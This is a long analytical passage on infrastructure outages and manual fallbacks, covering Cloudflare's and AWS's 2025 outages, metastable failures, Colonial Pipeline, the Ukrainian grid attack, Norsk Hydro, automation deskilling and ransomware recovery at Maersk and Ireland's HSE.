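Cloudflare had a larger failure on 18 November 2025, 17 days before its kill switch caused an outage. Its servers estimate how likely each web request is to come from a bot, using a list of traits in a "feature file". A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and another system quickly sent it to every server to protect customers against new kinds of bot.

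Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query returned duplicate entries when it ran on parts of the database that had received the change. The duplicates pushed the file, which normally listed about 60 traits, over the servers' limit of 200. The program that handled web traffic crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites began to see errors at 11:28.

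Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, so each new file was good or faulty depending on which part of the database had produced it. The whole network kept recovering and failing again, which made it difficult to test any explanation. If the change had reached half of the database, for example, a useless repair would have had a one-in-eight chance of being followed by three good files in a row, and so by 15 minutes of healthy service.

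The pattern suggested an attack, since attacks can also come in waves. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both. The team also focused at first on a data-storage service that was returning errors, but the crashing traffic program was causing those errors. At 13:05 they let that service and the company's login system bypass the current version of the program, which reduced the harm. Eventually every part of the database was producing faulty files, and the network stopped recovering.

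By 13:37 engineers were working to restore an older file, and at 14:24 they stopped the automatic creation and distribution of new ones. They confirmed that the older file worked, a check that Knight Capital's technicians had not made before their rollback. At 14:30 they sent it to every server and restarted the traffic program. If they had sent out a good file without stopping the automatic process, a faulty one would have replaced it within five minutes, while stopping the process alone would have left the last faulty file on the servers. In the 176 minutes between the first errors and the stop, the process could have produced about 35 files.

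After Cloudflare's engineers turned off the process that created new files, they could still put a good file into the distribution queue by hand. The pilots of flight 302 should have corrected the trim before they turned off the motor, because the motor was their best tool for correcting it. An emergency switch is safer if it disconnects the automation and leaves the operators' own commands working.

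Traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30, but the dashboard that customers use to control their websites became overloaded ten minutes later. Many people had been waiting to log in, and their repeated attempts added to the load. Cloudflare increased the dashboard's capacity and restored it at about 15:30. It promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and to build more kill switches.

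### The address that AWS's automation erased

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. Its servers were running, but the DNS entry that should have listed their addresses was empty.

AWS updates these entries automatically because servers are constantly joining and leaving. A program named the Planner writes plans that list the servers in use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work in separate locations and put the plans into effect, so that the updates continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies interfered with each other:

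1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine cleanup of very old plans and deleted the one that the first had just put into use.

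The deletion removed every server address from the entry. It also left the records in an inconsistent state. All three Enactors depended on those records, so none of them could apply another plan, despite the redundancy. If the first Enactor had repeated its check at the moment of writing, it would have rejected the old plan.

Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had repaired some of their own tools with temporary measures, and by 2:25 they had restored the address information by hand. AWS then turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

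### The second collapse at AWS

AWS also rents out virtual computers, which it calls EC2 instances. A management program keeps a "lease" on every physical server that runs them and must renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Instances already running kept working, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the management program began to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, which slowed the program further, until it could not complete any renewals even though the database it needed was working again.

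According to AWS, engineers had no established recovery procedure for this situation and took care not to make it worse. They tried several measures, then at 4:14 limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the program had renewed every lease.

The delay had created another backlog, in the system that connects new instances to the network. Until engineers cleared it at 10:36, many new instances started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, then began to fail. Their automatic health checks tested new instances before the connections were ready, so the automation removed working equipment as faulty, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checks, and the automation removed still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers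 disabled the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back and resolved the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m.

The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The missing address accounted directly for only 18 percent of that time.

### How a failure outlasts its cause

The collapse of the lease program was a metastable failure, one in which a feedback loop keeps a system overloaded after the original trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term in this sense and argued that failures with names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral" work the same way. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload on its own, but a vulnerable one works well only until an overload is large enough to start the loop, and then it needs outside help to recover.

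*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies how common the pattern is and gives a simple example with retries. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Interference from another task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, and the programs that sent them retry, doubling the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service is still overloaded because it is receiving 1,400 requests a second.

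Whether the service recovers can depend on how long the interference lasts. Suppose senders retry once if they get no answer within five seconds, and the service keeps working on requests whose senders have given up. While capacity is down to 600 requests a second, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. If the interference ends after 20 seconds, 2,000 requests are waiting, and at full capacity the service clears them in about seven seconds, before anyone has retried. If the interference lasts a minute, retries begin after about 35 seconds, and more than 23,000 requests are waiting by the end. Clearing those takes over 20 seconds even at full capacity, so the answers to new requests all arrive too late and every sender retries.

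At this point, repairing the interference has already done all the good it can. Operators can break the loop by accepting fewer new requests.

| Situation | Capacity per second | New requests | Retries | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Interference, once retries begin | 600 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Interference removed | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
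| Operators accept only 400 new requests | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Queue cleared, all requests accepted | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

With a total load of 800 requests a second, the queue shrinks by 200 requests a second and the service recovers in under two minutes. The operators then let the other users back in. If they wait ten minutes before cutting the load, the queue grows by another 240,000 requests and takes more than 20 minutes to clear at the same rate. Restarting the service and discarding the queue would then be faster. AWS's engineers combined a restart with a limit on new work.

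According to Huang and colleagues, a system always recovers once the trigger has gone if its load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work. In this example the limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500 requests a second, so a service receiving 700 was vulnerable from the start. If senders could retry twice, the limit would fall to 333, and with unlimited retries no load would be safe.

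### The evidence for cutting load

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in a search of more than 600 public incident reports, and added one from inside Twitter. These failures accounted for at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, among the reports that gave a duration, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the failures. About 45 percent had triggers such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, and about 35 percent involved a surge in demand.

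Engineers often began by repairing the trigger, for example by rolling back a change, which is sensible if the loop has not started. In more than half of the incidents, they also cut the load directly. Huang and colleagues had to rely on their own judgment where reports lacked detail. A survey of published reports also cannot show how often engineers ended an overload in time to prevent a metastable failure.

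Cutting the load does not always restore a service. At Twitter, a test with unusually heavy traffic left a service with a long queue. The waiting requests took up memory, so the service spent more of its time on garbage collection, the clearing of memory that programs no longer need. That slowed the work and lengthened the queue. As Huang and colleagues describe, operators cut the load twice, to more than 20 percent below its level before the peak, but the proportion of successful requests kept falling. The requests already waiting were enough to keep the loop going. The service recovered only when the operators restarted it.

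Companies could avoid many of these failures by running their systems well below capacity, but they would have to pay for equipment that mostly sat idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the combined system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. The resulting timeouts can also prevent the cache from refilling.

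A simpler protection is to limit the length of the queue. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a service that could answer ten requests a second and normally received five. Senders gave up after five seconds and could retry five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a service with room for 150 waiting requests did not recover in the remaining half-hour, but one with room for 35 did. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer comes after the sender has given up, while a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the service rejects more requests during the surge but can still answer the ones it accepts before their senders give up.

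Several of those researchers worked at AWS, and they presented the paper five months before the outage in Northern Virginia. They wrote that engineers had become much better at recognizing metastable failures, but not at predicting them. Testing every combination of settings on a real service would take too long, so they proposed using quick mathematical models to find dangerous combinations and confirming them with simulations and load tests. After the October outage, AWS said it would build tests of how the lease program recovers, and would limit new work in its network-configuration systems according to how much was already waiting.

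## Running the service by hand

Stopping a system stops whatever it was delivering, unless people can take over the work. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline in 15 minutes, but it could move only a small part of its normal volume by hand, and its chief executive agreed to pay a ransom. Ukrainian power companies lost control of their substations in December 2015 but restored power within hours because crews could still operate the equipment by hand. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, used paper to run many of its plants in 2019 and refused to pay its attackers.

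An organization that can run a service by hand can tolerate a longer shutdown, and stopping the system does less harm. It can therefore stop on weaker evidence of danger. But the manual fallback depends on people who still know how to do the work, and they get little practice when the work is automated.

### Colonial's quick stop

Colonial carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted systems on that network and wanted money for the key. A separate operational network controlled the pipeline. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive told Congress that the company did not know where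 the attack had started or how far it had spread. Staff halted the pipeline to keep the malicious software from reaching the operational network, if it had not done so already.

Colonial itself stopped a pipeline that, as far as anyone knew, was working. Blount had an interest in presenting this purely as a safety measure. CNN reported that month, citing people briefed on the matter, that the attack had also disabled the billing system and that the company worried about charging customers correctly. Safety and billing may both have played a part. If billing did, a manual fallback for a pipeline has to include a way to record who received which fuel.

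Colonial's shutdown went well. The employee told the control center's supervisor, who ordered all operations to halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed by 6:10 that the whole pipeline had stopped. Everyone at Colonial has the authority to stop work if they think the system is unsafe, and they had trained to do so. Knight Capital's technicians had no such instruction and took 45 minutes to stop one router.

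Colonial took five and a half days to restart its pipeline. Within hours, with help from the security firm Mandiant, it had some local lines running manually. Employees read instruments on site and reported the figures, because the pipeline could not be monitored from the control center. To inspect the pipeline, they drove more than 29,000 miles, which is over five times its length. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May.

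Polly Trottenberg, the deputy transportation secretary, told the Senate that Colonial was able within days to move nearly a million barrels by hand (Trottenberg, 2021, *Pipeline Cybersecurity*). The pipeline can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, or about 2.4 million barrels, so in five and a half days it would normally have moved about 13 million barrels. If Trottenberg's figure covers the whole shutdown, manual operation delivered about 8 percent of normal output.

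That was far too little to prevent shortages. Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response* reports higher gasoline prices and gas stations short of fuel. Drivers made this worse by panic-buying.

### What the ransom bought

Colonial was negotiating with DarkSide by the afternoon of the attack, and paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool before it knew whether its backups were usable. Blount told Congress that checking them would take several days, Government Technology reported. If the backups were corrupted and Colonial didn't have the tool, he said, it would have had to rebuild its systems, which might have kept the pipeline shut for a week.

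A Mandiant executive told the same hearing that Colonial could restore its systems from its backups, which made the payment unnecessary, although Blount could not have known this when he approved it. Blount said the tool had helped "to some degree", according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), and a month after the attack the company was still restoring some systems. The Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, as reported in FCW's *Colonial CEO defends $4.3M ransomware payment* (2021).

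He paid the ransom in case the backups were bad, which seemed worth the money because every extra day without the pipeline was so harmful. If Colonial had been able to move half its normal volume by hand, it could have taken the time to check the backups before paying. The staff shut down the pipeline even though they had no fallback, but the lack of one put pressure on the next decision, about how to get it running again.

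### The regulator's case against Colonial

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline safety regulator, thought Colonial should have been better prepared. In May 2022 it issued a notice of probable violation and proposed penalties of $986,400. An operator can contest such a notice before PHMSA makes a final order.

The main allegation concerned a federal rule that requires pipeline companies to test, every year, an internal communication plan for operating the pipeline manually and safely. Valves and pumps along a pipeline affect one another, so a worker who opens a valve in Georgia needs to know what is happening in Alabama. Staff in the control center normally monitor and coordinate the whole line. Without them, workers at each site have to coordinate by telephone or radio. PHMSA alleged that Colonial had not prepared and tested a plan at six locations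 between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. In its view, Colonial was therefore "not prepared for manual restart and operation", and improvising created extra risks to the pipeline. PHMSA also said the lack of planning had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown.

Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that represents the industry, argued in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that PHMSA was asking for more than its rule required, because the rule barely mentions manual operation. The firm also objected that the penalty complicates a company's decision to shut down. The second objection matters more for safety, because executives who expect an emergency stop to bring a fine may hesitate to order one. But PHMSA proposed the penalty for an untested plan, not for the stop. A company can test its plan, and an inspector can check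 that it has, before any emergency. Regulators can limit the harm to future shutdown decisions by penalizing a missing test whether or not an attack follows.

According to PubKGroup, Deputy Secretary Trottenberg said the department would also ask other pipeline operators whether they could get running manually.

### Closing the breakers in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within about 30 minutes and switched off substations. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers who could only watch. About 225,000 customers lost power. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations.

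The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They wiped computers and permanently disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not switch the power back on remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training institute SANS and E-ISAC, a group that shares security information among North American utilities, says the attackers "burned the bridges" behind them. They also flooded one company's call center with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting where the power was out.

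The attackers had destroyed the remote controls, but the substation equipment still worked, and a person could close the breakers on site. The companies switched to manual operation and restored service within three to six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*.

The Ukrainian power companies restored electricity long before they regained control of their systems. Two months after the attack, the American government's alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), reported that the companies were still working under constraints. Where the communication devices were dead, control room operators could not monitor or command a substation, so they had to send a crew to deal with any new fault. Customers probably would have noticed the difference in a winter storm with many faults at once, though not on a quiet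 day.

E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping enough spare communication devices to replace those an attacker destroys, and planning to run the grid as smaller separate sections that crews can recover one by one. They also recommend that companies rehearse cutting off remote access and disconnecting whole parts of the control system, so that only manual commands work. A utility with crews ready could have done this as soon as its operators saw breakers opening on their own. That would have cut the intruders off from the remote controls, though the utility would also have lost them for a while.

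The Ukrainian result may not apply to more automated grids. Outsiders could open the three companies' breakers remotely, but the companies still had enough field staff to close them by hand. E-ISAC and SANS caution that the same attack could have a different impact in another country. A utility that has closed its local depots because it can operate everything from the control room would take longer to get staff to 30 substations.

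### Norsk Hydro on paper

Ransomware spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, on 19 March 2019. BBC News reported that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Hydro disconnected its plants from one another, told staff to leave their computers off and moved as much work as it could to manual operation. It restored its systems from backups instead of paying the ransom.

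How well each plant kept running depended on what it had used the computers for. Hydro's power stations ran normally, and so did its smelters, though with more manual work than usual. The metal in a smelter solidifies if production stops for more than a few hours. The worst trouble was in Extruded Solutions, the division that presses aluminum into shapes to order. Its machines worked, but staff had lost the orders and specifications they needed to know what to make. They worked from printed copies where they had them. BBC News reported that some long-retired workers came back to show colleagues how to run the lines the old way.

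In the first days the division produced about half its normal output. After a week most of it was back to 70 or 80 percent, but one unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated that the first full week had cost it 300 to 350 million kroner (about $35–41 million), mostly in lost sales and margins at Extruded Solutions, and put the total for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million. More than half of the loss therefore fell in the first week or so, when the fallback was producing the least.

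The attack was still expensive, but because Hydro could work by hand, its managers, unlike Blount, did not have to choose between paying a ransom and producing almost nothing. They could also turn customers away for a few weeks without endangering anyone, whereas Irish hospitals, which went back to paper after a ransomware attack in 2021, could not safely turn away emergency patients.

### Bainbridge's ironies

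The retired workers at Hydro had learned their jobs before computers took over part of them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that industry was relying on such skills without replacing them. She was writing about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft.

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable.
2. They automate the parts they understand well enough to program. The operator keeps whatever is left over, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
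3. Automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator has to take over when the task is at its hardest.
4. Taking over well requires practice, but the automation does the routine work that used to provide it. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.
5. The operator also starts without a clear picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency nobody has that time.

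Watching for rare failures does not keep people prepared, either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

Several earlier failures fit Bainbridge's argument. When FirstEnergy's operators needed to cut off customers in 2003, they had never done so in a major emergency. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to turn a heavily loaded manual trim wheel that pilots almost never used. But Bainbridge argued from existing research and ran no new experiment. Cases chosen after a disaster will tend to support the argument, so tests on working professionals are a fairer check.

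### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots through routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation switched on. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

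So Bainbridge was right about one kind of skill and too pessimistic about another, at least for people who had thoroughly learned to fly by hand. The experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. It is also hard to generalize from sixteen people in one type of simulator. The results don't cover a later generation with less manual experience, the group Bainbridge worried about most.

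The distinction is useful for planning a fallback. Someone who has not closed a valve for five years can probably still close it, but is more likely to have forgotten which valve to close, in what order and with what effect 50 miles away. PHMSA's complaint against Colonial concerned this second kind of work, and a drill in which staff simply operate each valve would not test it.

### Doctors without their AI assistant

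The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Afterwards the doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

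| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points), which chance alone is unlikely to explain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the marks become less attentive when the marks are missing.

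The table also shows that the rate with AI was lower than the rate before its introduction. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, it should have been higher. The centers performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 percent more than the 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or may have seen patients with fewer adenomas. Either change could account for some of the fall that the researchers attribute to lost skill. An experiment that assigned some doctors to work with AI and others without it, then tested both groups unaided, would separate these explanations.

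If the effect is real, it appeared within three months in doctors with long experience, much faster than most organizations would expect. Doctors do not know when they miss an adenoma, so a hospital would learn of the decline only by regularly measuring their unaided performance.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. If a system is better than people and almost always available, requiring everyone to stay in practice could do more harm than the occasional outage. But the organization then has to stop counting those people as its fallback, or at least lower its estimate of what they can do.

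### Measuring a fallback

Three quantities describe a manual fallback: what share of normal output it can deliver, how many trained people it needs on each shift, and how many days it can continue. Many plans include none of these, only a statement that staff will "revert to manual procedures".

The share of output matters most when customers have some stock to draw on. Suppose a town gets all its fuel from one pipeline and has enough in storage for B days of normal sales. Let q be the share of normal deliveries that the company can make by hand, and k the rate at which customers buy, with 1 as normal. The stock lasts

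T = B / (k − q)

With five days of stock (B = 5), the tolerable time comes out as follows.

| Share delivered by hand (q) | Normal buying (k = 1) | Panic buying (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 days | 3.3 days |
| 8%, roughly Colonial's share | 5.4 days | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 10 days | 5.0 days |
| 80% | 25 days | 7.1 days |

A fallback of 8 percent makes stocks last less than half a day longer. A fallback of 50 percent makes them last twice as long if people buy normally, but panic buying cancels the gain, so persuading drivers not to fill up early can help as much as a large investment in manual capacity. The formula treats all output alike, but a company that can deliver only 8 percent may still do a great deal of good by supplying ambulances and hospitals first. Its plan should name those customers.

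The number of people needed depends on whether they have to restore the service or keep running it. If a crew of two needed an hour to reach each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations and close its breakers, ten crews, or 20 people, could restore them all in three hours. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock would take 126 people, because a week has 168 hours and a normal working week about 40, so each post needs 4.2 people. The company could manage with 60 for a short time if everyone worked 12 hours every day. These figures are only illustrative, but a utility that has planned only for restoration may find on the second day that it has too few people to keep the service running.

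When a company counts the staff who could run a service by hand, it should include only people who have done the work recently and are on shift or within reach. It may have 40 employees with the right certificate but only two who could do the job tonight. Hydro was lucky to have its retired workers, and they will not always be available.

A fallback lasts until something it depends on runs out, such as rested staff, printed forms, spare parts or customers' patience. Backlogs also limit how long it can last. A factory that runs at half its output for a week falls three and a half days behind, and if it can later run at 5 percent above normal, it needs 70 days to catch up. Staff also have to enter the paper records into the computers afterwards, on top of their ordinary work.

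On these measures the three companies compare as follows.

| Company | Output by hand | Duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | About 8% of normal volume | 5½ days | No tested way to coordinate the line |
| Ukrainian power companies | Power restored after 3–6 hours | At least 2 months of constrained operation | Little remote view or control of damaged sites |
| Norsk Hydro, Extruded Solutions | About 50%, then 70–80% after a week in most units | Weeks | Lost orders and specifications |

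### Keeping the fallback alive

An organization can get these figures only by running the service by hand and timing it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be too dangerous or expensive. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. Training therefore has to cover general methods of diagnosing faults as well as set responses to known failures.

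Running a service by hand for practice is usually slower than normal operation and sometimes more dangerous. A mistake during a drill on a live fuel pipeline, for example, could cause the spill that the drill was meant to prevent. A company can start small, as with drills for emergency access. It should choose staff from the ordinary roster, because the best volunteers may not be on duty when the system fails. It should also take away maps and order lists, since the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues did well until they lost such aids.

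For some systems, practice would not help, because people never did the work at that scale. Nobody could have routed Knight's orders or Cloudflare's web traffic by hand. The owner of such a system has to decide in advance which small part of the service is essential and keep a simpler way to deliver it, such as an older program or a second supplier. Customers have to be able to go without the rest.

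## Rebuilding after ransomware

After a ransomware attack, an organization cannot safely switch its computers back on, because the intruder may still control them. It has to rebuild them from copies the intruder has not touched. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its systems in 2017 with the help of one server that happened to be offline. Ireland's health service received the key to its encrypted files for free in 2021 and still needed four months to recover. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills, paid a $22 million ransom and took about nine months to restore its main service.

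### How ransomware takes control

Ransomware encrypts files so that they cannot be read without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. An attack often begins with a stolen password or an infected attachment that gives the intruder access to one account or computer. The intruder then tries to take over administrators' accounts and, through them, the directory, which is the central list of an organization's accounts and computers and what each is allowed to do. Other computers on the network check the directory before they let anyone in, so an intruder who controls it can get into almost any of them and lock out the staff.

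By this point the owner has lost control, although everything still works. The intruder may then copy confidential data, threatening to publish it later, and look for the backups. If the backups are connected to the same network, the ransomware can encrypt them along with everything else.

Ransomware attackers encrypt data at the end of an attack, and the owner may not notice anything until then. In Ireland, they did this 57 days after the first infection, and at Change Healthcare, nine days after the break-in.

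### The order of a clean rebuild

1. Isolate the network. While it is still connected, the intruder can damage whatever staff restore.
2. Establish what can be trusted. Investigators work out when the intruder got in and which machines the intruder reached, because a backup made after that date may contain the intruder's programs.
3. Restore the directory and replace its passwords. Without it, servers and programs cannot recognize staff or one another. If the intruder still has an administrator's account, every machine that joins the directory is exposed again.
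4. Restore core services such as the network, storage and security monitoring, which all the applications need.
5. Restore the applications, starting with the most urgent. Their data should come from the same moment. If a hospital restores its patient list from Monday and its test results from Wednesday, some results will belong to patients who are not on the list.
6. Check each system before reconnecting it, since one infected machine can start the attack again.

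Some of this work can overlap. Staff can prepare new laptops while specialists repair the directory, but nobody can use them to log in to the company's systems until the directory works. A delay in an early step therefore holds up everything after it. The people doing the work also need phones, accounts and access routes that do not rely on the directory.

### Maersk and the server in Ghana

On 27 June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through Maersk's network. CIO Dive describes it as a wiper, a program meant to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. Maersk could not have recovered by paying, because the attackers had no working key to sell.

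Maersk kept control of its ships but lost the systems that took bookings, tracked cargo and let trucks through terminal gates. It also lost its internet phones and nearly 50,000 laptops, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Staff quickly set up 2,000 replacements, many from high-street shops.

Maersk could replace laptops, but not the information in its directory. Servers called domain controllers, spread across many offices, each held a copy of the directory and constantly updated one another. If one failed, it could fetch the data again from the rest. This protects against the loss of a few servers, but not against a program that reaches all of them at once. NotPetya destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, which was offline, reportedly because of a power cut. Maersk used that copy to restart its core services. BTW Media's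 *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that the story comes from journalism, not from an official forensic report.

A company with more copies is more likely to have one that happens to be offline when an attack hits. If each copy is offline 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline is about 10 percent with ten copies and about 63 percent with 100. A company is much safer if it deliberately keeps a recent copy disconnected. It has to connect that copy now and then to update it, so keeping two and connecting only one at a time is safer still.

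Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he thought would normally take six months (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). The consulting firm Deloitte, which helped with the rebuild, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding Maersk's core IT, including more than 60,000 laptops, took five weeks and involved over 130 Deloitte staff. Both companies had a reason to praise the effort. Their accounts are compatible if the ten days cover the first working versions and the five weeks cover the rest.

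Snabe also said that Maersk's volume fell by only 20 percent while the company worked essentially without computers. Colonial Pipeline, by comparison, managed only about 8 percent of its normal output by hand. Part of Maersk's volume may have been cargo that customers had booked before the attack. Despite the limited drop in volume, the incident cost Maersk $250–300 million.

### Eight weeks of warnings in Ireland

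The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 locations. After the 2021 ransomware attack, its board commissioned an outside review from PwC. The review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that staff could have caught the intruder on several occasions.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | An employee opens an infected spreadsheet. | Nobody notices. |
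| 31 March | Antivirus software on the same computer detects two tools that ransomware groups often use. | The software is set to monitor, not block. Nobody opens an investigation. |
| 7 May | The intruder reaches the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software detects one of the tools on six of them. | The HSE does not see the alerts until its security supplier points them out on 12 and 13 May. |
| 10 May | A hospital asks its own supplier about similar alerts. | The supplier replies that the risk is low. |
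| 12 May | A second hospital tells the HSE that it is under attack, apparently from the HSE's network. | The HSE investigates and concludes that the hospital is the source. |
| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. | The security team asks for the servers to be restarted. |
| 14 May, 1:00 a.m. | The ransomware starts. | Hospitals begin reporting failures at 2:50. |

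FirstEnergy's operators had made the same mistake in Ohio in 2003, when they decided that the trouble was on a neighbor's grid. The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff, two of them students, for more than 70,000 devices. PwC found that the staff lacked the expertise to understand the alerts, but expert help was available. The second hospital called in outside specialists and reset 4,500 passwords, and Ireland's Department of Health installed better monitoring software after its own warning. Both largely avoided damage. PwC thinks a similar response would probably have spared the HSE most of the damage.

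Staff found encrypted servers in the data center at 4:36 a.m. and decided within about half an hour to disconnect the national health network. They then switched off all of the HSE's systems. PwC considered this the most practical choice, because the network had few internal barriers and the HSE could not isolate only the infected part. Management estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80 percent of the HSE's systems.

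Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and staff carried laboratory requests and results to and from the lab by hand. At one hospital nobody could look up appointments, so patients had to bring their letters. A surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, and learned that the patient had already had the operation. Five centers stopped radiotherapy, partly because they could not see patients' treatment plans. On the first morning 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations, though emergency care continued.

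The services that still used paper records coped best. The vaccination program also did well because its booking system ran in the cloud, separately from the HSE's network, and was offline for only a few hours. PwC could not measure the harm to patients because the records were incomplete and the pandemic was also disrupting care.

### A free key and four more months

The HSE and the Irish government announced on the first day that they would not pay. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key anyway. A security firm working for the HSE confirmed the next day that the key worked, and built a more stable version of the decryption program.

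| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community health applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack and 123 days after the key had proved to work, the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the 130 days with an average of 70 for other incidents, and the 57 days the HSE took to detect the intruder with an average of 207. The second comparison makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the HSE noticed the intruder only because the ransomware had started.

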